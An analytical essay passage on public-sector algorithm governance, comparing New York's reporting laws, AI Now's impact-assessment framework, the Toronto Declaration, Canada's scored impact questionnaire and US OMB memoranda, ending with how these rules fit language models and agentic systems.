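In January 2020, NYCLU (2020) complained to the council that the report gave New Yorkers little information on how the city used these systems. The criticism is fair, but most of the fault lies with the city, which had withheld the information, and with the council, which had not required anyone to supply it.

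The shadow report followed on 4 December. Richardson and her contributors wrote it before seeing the official report, so it criticises the process more than the findings. They describe a public forum that the chairs ended half an hour early after people began asking questions, and community meetings that never appeared on the task force's website.

Their own recommendations are much more specific. Vendors would have to hand over details of their data and any records of validation or bias testing. This would have addressed the problem Brauneis and Goodman encountered, where agencies had nothing useful to disclose. An agency would have 20 days to explain a decision to the person affected, or five working days for critical decisions such as benefits eligibility. If a system caused harm, the agency would have to stop using it immediately, provided a comparable non-automated process existed. Otherwise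 it would have to announce a redesign and involve the people affected.

The coalition's rule is more practical than the ban in AI Now's 2017 recommendation because it addresses what an agency would do instead, which was Idaho's difficulty. But the rule would take effect only after someone had shown harm, so a secret or untested system could run until then. The 2017 recommendation would have stopped such a system on those grounds alone.

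### What agencies disclose

De Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer by executive order on the day he released the official report. His successor as mayor, Eric Adams, discontinued the post in 2022 when he set up a central technology office, according to City & State (2023), a magazine on New York politics.

A week after the official report came out, Peter Koo, a city council member who had chaired the technology committee earlier that year, introduced a bill for annual reporting on agencies' algorithmic tools. It became Local Law 35 of 2022. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation collects the reports, most recently in *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026).

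| Year covered | Tools reported | Agencies reporting any |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 11 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 |
| 2024 | 55 | 13 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 |

Of the 58 agencies that took part for 2025, 39 reported no tools. The health department reported the most, with 17, while the police reported three. The rise since 2022 could mean that agencies are using more algorithms, reporting them more fully, or both.

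Local Law 35 defines an "algorithmic tool" more narrowly than Local Law 49 defined an automated decision system. The technology office breaks the definition into three criteria, and agencies must report only the tools that meet all three. A tool must use machine learning, predictive analytics or a similar method, it must make decisions about policies or help to make or implement them, and those decisions must materially affect the public's rights, benefits, safety or interests. Agencies therefore don't have to list every spreadsheet, but a simple formula like Idaho's might not meet the first criterion, no matter how much it affected people.

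The entries are informative about a tool's purpose. The city's child welfare agency, for instance, uses a model to estimate which children under investigation are most likely to suffer physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months. The agency handles about 50,000 investigations a year and can give roughly 3,000 of them an extra quality review, so it picks those with the highest scores. The entry describes the data. According to the entry, no vendor was involved, and neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores.

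The agency trained the model on 815,284 past observations and tested it on another 205,241, but the entry does not give the test results or compare errors across racial groups. The agency's entries for two other models, which rank families for housing help and for extra support at case meetings, omit the same information. None of the three entries includes source code or a way for outsiders to run their own tests. Readers can therefore learn much more than they could in 2017 about what these models do, but they still cannot check them as AI Now's minimum standard would require.

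Agencies also decide for themselves what to report. As of an October 2024 council hearing, the technology office had no way to independently verify all their submissions, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024). Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez noted, in citymeetings.nyc's transcript, that reports before 2023 included both the number of tools agencies identified and the number they reported, while later ones included only the second. As a result, the public could no longer see how many tools agencies had considered and left out. An official said the change came with the move from the old executive order to Local Law 35.

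### Audits and a new office

In 2023 the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, audited the city's handling of AI in child welfare, the police, education and the buildings department, and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". That October the technology office published an AI Action Plan with 37 actions, according to its 2025 progress report. DiNapoli published a follow-up audit on 27 August 2026. It found that the city had only partially carried out each of his three recommendations, and still lacked requirements for approving AI tools and procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias, according to Smart Cities Dive. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) adds that the city had no complete inventory of its tools and that some risk assessments were voluntary. The technology office pointed to the record number of tools in its latest report.

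On 25 November 2025 the city council passed three bills that it called the GUARD Act. City & State (2025) counted this as at least the council's third attempt in six years to regulate the city's algorithms. Local Law 188 creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, Local Law 193 has the office set minimum standards for agencies, and Local Law 195 requires it to list the AI systems it has assessed before use. These assessments resemble the algorithmic impact assessments that AI Now proposed in 2018, which are structured reviews of a system's risks before an agency adopts it. The resemblance alone does not show that the council took the idea from AI Now. The council also passed a bill that became Local Law 25 of 2026. tldrgov's *Committee on Technology* (2025) lists the bill as requiring a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

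The new office goes well beyond Local Law 35, which only requires agencies to describe the algorithmic tools they use. According to the summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), its job is assessing risks before deployment, taking complaints from the public and "conducting corrective action". It is unclear from the summary whether that includes ordering an agency to stop using a tool. The city had to create the office by June 2026. In July, City Hall told City & State that it had budgeted for six posts, but by late August it had announced nothing further about the office's work.

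Neither Local Law 49 nor Local Law 35 required any agency to stop using a system. Agencies may have retired tools for other reasons, but City & State found in August 2026 that existing uses of AI appeared largely to continue. One of these is the child welfare agency's abuse model, which the agency first used in May 2018, the month de Blasio appointed the task force, and retrained in 2025.

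## From a ban to conditions for use: the Toronto Declaration, Canada and the US government

Three months after New York created its task force, AI Now published the procedure that its 2017 recommendation had lacked. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) sets out what a public agency should do before it adopts an automated decision system and while it uses one. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who co-wrote it, had also worked on the 2017 report. The paper describes the earlier recommendation as a call to end the use of "unaudited" black boxes in core public agencies, though the original wording was not limited to unaudited systems. Under the paper's description, an agency could keep a system too complex for anyone to understand, provided that someone had audited it.

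The framework borrows from environmental law, which requires US federal agencies to assess a project's effects before going ahead with it. Andrew Selbst, who co-edited the 2017 report, had already proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing software, which forecasts crime. The report cited his proposal.

### AI Now's procedure

An agency would start by publishing its definition of an automated decision system, even if it believed it had none, so that the public could object if the definition was too narrow. It would then disclose each system it used or planned to use, with its purpose, reach and timetable. Next it would assess each system itself for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and explain how it would deal with them. Finally, it would publish a plan for giving outside researchers access once the system was running. The public could comment on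 all of this before the agency committed itself. Anyone who thought the agency had hidden a system or assessed it badly could then go to an oversight body or a court. The agency would repeat the process regularly, perhaps every two years.

Reisman and colleagues say a school agency's definition should cover systems such as EVAAS, which produced Houston's teacher scores. Under their procedure, the Houston district would have had to ask the vendor, SAS, about trade secrecy before signing a contract. The framework would have vendors waive trade secrecy over testing, validation and unequal effects on different groups. If SAS had refused the waiver, the district could have chosen another way to rate teachers before it began basing dismissals on the scores.

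The 2017 recommendation treated opacity as a reason to stop using a system. The framework instead makes agencies produce the evidence that people would need to argue for stopping it, and leaves the final decision to an oversight body or a court. The 2017 report named no one to make that decision. Under the framework, a black box can stay in use if nobody challenges it or if the challenge fails.

The framework's timing is a weakness because, despite AI Now's earlier comparison with drug trials, it gives outside researchers access only after an agency has started using the system, for example within six months. They can ask for an earlier review if the agency's own assessment is inadequate, but they would have to judge that without having tested the system. Reisman and colleagues also acknowledge that auditing could become an unpaid burden on researchers and communities, and suggest that governments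 pay auditors or fund an independent oversight office.

They don't expect every audit to need source code, since a system's inputs, outputs and some basic information about its algorithm are often enough. They also don't think explaining individual decisions is sufficient, and give the example of New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which more than 80% of those stopped were Black or Latino men. An explanation of one stop would not have revealed that pattern.

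### The Toronto Declaration

The clearest documented influence of the 2017 recommendation is on the Toronto Declaration, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*. Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now published it on 16 May 2018. Under paragraph 32(c), states should avoid black-box systems that nobody can properly examine or hold to account, and should not use them at all in high-risk contexts. Its footnote cites only the AI Now 2017 Report. Another footnote, on impact assessments, cites AI Now's 2018 framework.

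The declaration keeps the ban for high-risk uses and weakens it to "avoid" for others. It does not define "high-risk", although it mentions criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and housing as areas where the risk of harm may be high. It may also be stricter than AI Now about complexity, because it requires systems to be explainable and intelligible. A neural network that outsiders can test but nobody can understand might not meet that requirement.

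The declaration relies on international human rights law, which applies in many more countries than the US due process rules behind AI Now's recommendation. The declaration does not bind any government, but the treaties it cites bind the states that joined them. Those treaties prohibit discrimination, and a state could use a secret system without breaking that prohibition if the system treated every group equally. Paragraph 32(c) therefore goes further than the treaty provisions it rests on.

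### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal departments must follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019. It applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. Older systems are exempt until a department changes them significantly. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 institutions. It does not cover the tax agency, the armed forces or national security systems.

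Whether a system is covered depends on whether it replaces or assists human judgement in a decision that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests, not on the technology it uses. A program that checks whether an applicant is 18, as a regulation requires, is exempt because the check involves no judgement. A simple formula can be covered if the people who wrote it used their own judgement to choose the criteria, so a Canadian version of Idaho's care-budget spreadsheet would probably be covered.

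Before a department puts a system into use, it must complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment. This is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about what the department has done to reduce the risk, worth up to 77. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the scoring rule. If R is the risk score and M the mitigation score, the final score S is:

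S = R, if M is less than 80% of 77

S = 0.85 × R, if M is 80% of 77 or more

The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's impact level. The table shows some of the requirements for each level under the 2023 version of the directive.

| Impact level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or none | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | None |
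| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide alone | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must decide | Head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must decide | Treasury Board |

Departments must also tell people about systems at Level II and above. At the higher levels, they must explain to a person why they were refused, while at the lowest level they only need to publish an explanation of common results.

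One system that went through the process helps run Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describe a machine-learning model that ranks a backlog of claims needing recalculation, so that officers can start with those that matter most to claimants or the programme. A claimant ranked low could wait longer for money, though the model does not decide what anyone receives. The directive covers the model because it helps officers decide which cases to handle first.

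Suppose a model like this had a hypothetical risk score of 90 out of 169. That is 53%, which puts it at Level III. If the department earned 61 mitigation points, just under 80%, the model would stay at Level III. With 62 points, the risk score would fall to 76.5, or 45%, and the model would drop to Level II, so the head of the department would no longer have to approve it. For a system that decided claims itself, the same extra point would remove the requirement that a person make the final decision.

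Only 10 of the 77 mitigation points are for consultation. A department could therefore consult nobody, earn all the other points and still get the reduction. AI Now's framework, by contrast, made public comment a separate step that an agency could not replace with better paperwork.

The questionnaire also gives opacity little weight. All the questions about the algorithm, including whether it can explain its outputs, are worth at most 15 points, less than 9% of the total. A system that nobody could understand might therefore be rated Level I if little depended on its decisions. This is reasonable for low-stakes uses, but the directive does not forbid a system at any level simply because it is too complex to understand.

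The rule for missing information is harder to defend. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on questions about risk, the less a department knows about a system it has bought, the safer the system can appear and the fewer safeguards it may need.

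The directive partly makes up for this by limiting vendors' secrecy. Under the 2023 text, a department that licensed proprietary software had to receive and keep every released version, and the government kept the right to test the software or have outsiders audit it. Houston's school district had no such copy of EVAAS. AI Now had wanted systems to be routinely open to public auditing and testing, whereas the Canadian right applies when access is needed for an audit, investigation or court case, and the government chooses the auditors.

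### Whether the drafters used AI Now's work

Canada's questionnaire has the same name as AI Now's framework, and some of the directive's wording is very close to the framework's. Reisman and colleagues suggested that a school agency's definition might cover "systems, tools, or statistical models" used to evaluate teachers. Canada's directive covers "any system, tool, or statistical model" behind an official decision about a client. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a 2018 paper by Corriveau, an adviser who worked on the questionnaire, does not cite AI Now but lists similar goals, including more capacity within government to evaluate systems and more scope for external review.

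The dates show that Canada was working on the subject independently. The version history of a white paper by the Government of Canada (2018) begins in July 2017, three months before AI Now's report. The November 2017 entry records that a "risk test" was removed because it belonged in a directive, so the Treasury Board's staff were already considering both several months before the 2018 framework appeared. The white paper discusses the black-box problem at length and warns that a government using models it cannot understand or access hands some of its power to a private company, but its notes do not cite AI Now either.

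The drafters may well have taken the name and some wording from AI Now, since the overlap seems unlikely to be a coincidence. But no acknowledgement confirms this, and the plan to assess and regulate these systems came first.

### Departments that assess themselves

The official responsible for the programme that will use a system is also responsible for assessing it. That official has a reason to want a low score, because a higher level brings more work and needs approval from someone more senior. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* calls the Canadian version "checklist-style". Reisman and colleagues had foreseen this danger, so they wanted the public to be able to challenge an inadequate assessment. Under Canada's directive, people can use existing appeals against a decision about themselves, but they get no new way to challenge the assessment.

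Expert review is a partial check. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows academics, advocacy groups, officials from other parts of government and outside vendors to act as reviewers. A department can therefore meet the requirement without involving anyone who speaks for the people affected. Before it starts using the system, the department must publish at least a plain-language summary of the review, which critics can examine.

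There is little evidence on compliance. *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* (Borthwick, 2021) reported early signs that compliance might be a problem. By August 2024, the federal police and the veterans' department were among those that had assessed systems, according to *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024). Published assessments show which departments took part, but not how many systems went unassessed.

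The Treasury Board has kept revising the rules. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, consultation on a fourth review ran until January 2025, and publication was planned for late that spring. The May 2026 guidance for the questionnaire describes a duty to review, approve and update published assessments on a schedule, while the 2023 text required departments only to review and update them. The added approval makes it harder for an assessment to go out of date unnoticed, but each department still reviews its own assessments.

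### Washington's minimum practices

The US federal government came closer to AI Now's original demand, because it told agencies to stop using systems that did not meet its conditions. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-24-10. It covered AI that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had to assess each system's impact, test it in realistic conditions, have it independently evaluated, and monitor it in use. If a system affected rights, they also had to check for discrimination, consult the communities affected, and tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. Agencies had to stop using any system that did not comply by 1 December 2024, unless they had an extension or a waiver.

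The Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21 in April 2025. The new memorandum has a single category of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, impact assessment and monitoring | Required | Required |
| Human oversight and a route of appeal | Oversight required; appeals only for AI affecting rights | Required, with appeals where appropriate |
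| Specific duties to check for and reduce discrimination | Yes | No, but assessments must consider civil rights |
| Notice to people harmed by a decision | Required for AI affecting rights | No separate duty |
| Systems that do not comply | Agency must stop using them | Agency must stop using them |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

The later memorandum kept the sanction but removed some conditions. It also gave agencies another year, although the first deadline had passed four months earlier. Removing the duty to notify people matters for due process, because someone who does not know software contributed to a decision is unlikely to appeal on that ground.

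Both memoranda let an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or seriously obstruct critical work. The waiver option addresses the problem Idaho faced, the lack of a replacement. It also lets the agency decide when its own work is too important to interrupt, though the agency must publish a summary of its waivers.

There is no documented link between either memorandum and AI Now. Both are based on federal legislation about government AI and on presidential orders. Their test also differs from AI Now's, since an agency's duties depend on what a system does to people, and the agency can use a neural network that nobody can follow if it passes that test.

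### Language models

All these rules were written with systems that score or sort people in mind. Agencies now also buy language models, which write text in response to instructions. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides government AI into five types. Hand-coded systems follow rules that people wrote. "Glass-box" systems learn their rules from data, but experts can read them. Black-box systems learn rules that even experts cannot meaningfully inspect. General-purpose systems, such as language models, are black boxes that a developer trains for broad use and others then adapt. Agentic systems are general-purpose systems that take actions of their own.

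The typology uses "black box" more narrowly than AI Now did, only for systems that are too complex for an expert to understand. A vendor's secret formula would be a glass box if an expert who obtained it could understand it. Disclosure fully remedies that kind of secrecy, but a language model remains a black box even if its developer publishes everything about it.

Agencies also have less control over a language model than over a model they trained themselves. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that agencies may rely on the developer's general test results and not test the model on their own work. Their example is New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on outside companies' models and was supposed to help business owners with regulations. It wrongly told them employers could take a share of workers' tips. AI Now objected to the same lack of validation in 2017, when it included pre-trained models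 in its recommendation.

Canada's directive would cover some uses of language models but not others. The Government of Canada's guide lists as covered a chatbot that recommends a course of action to an officer, and a system that summarises a client's information so that an officer can judge eligibility. It excludes a chatbot that directs people to government websites. A chatbot like MyCity does more than that, because it gives advice that people may act on, but it makes no decision about them, so the directive probably would not cover it. M-25-21 has a similar gap, because advice to a shop owner is unlikely to be the basis for a government decision.

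Where the directive does apply, some of its requirements are hard to meet. The 2023 text required departments to obtain and keep every version of the software, but vendors usually run large language models on their own cloud servers, so a department may be unable to do this. Under the guide, an upgrade to a system's analytical capabilities also needs a new assessment, so a department whose vendor replaces the model several times a year would have to reassess each time or keep using an older version.

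An officer who has to explain a decision can ask a language model why it recommended refusing a claim and get a fluent answer, but Rystrøm and colleagues point out that the answer may not reflect what produced the recommendation. A department that passed it on to the claimant could appear to meet its duty to explain while giving her the wrong grounds for an appeal. It would be safer to have the officer give reasons based on the file and the law, and to test the model separately by changing one fact in a case and checking whether the recommendation changes.

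Agentic systems are harder to assess in advance because they choose their own steps as they work. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that agencies need to be able to watch and interrupt these systems while they run. They also find that no current test accurately measures how well such systems perform administrative tasks, so an agency that wanted to validate a system before using it would have to design its own test.
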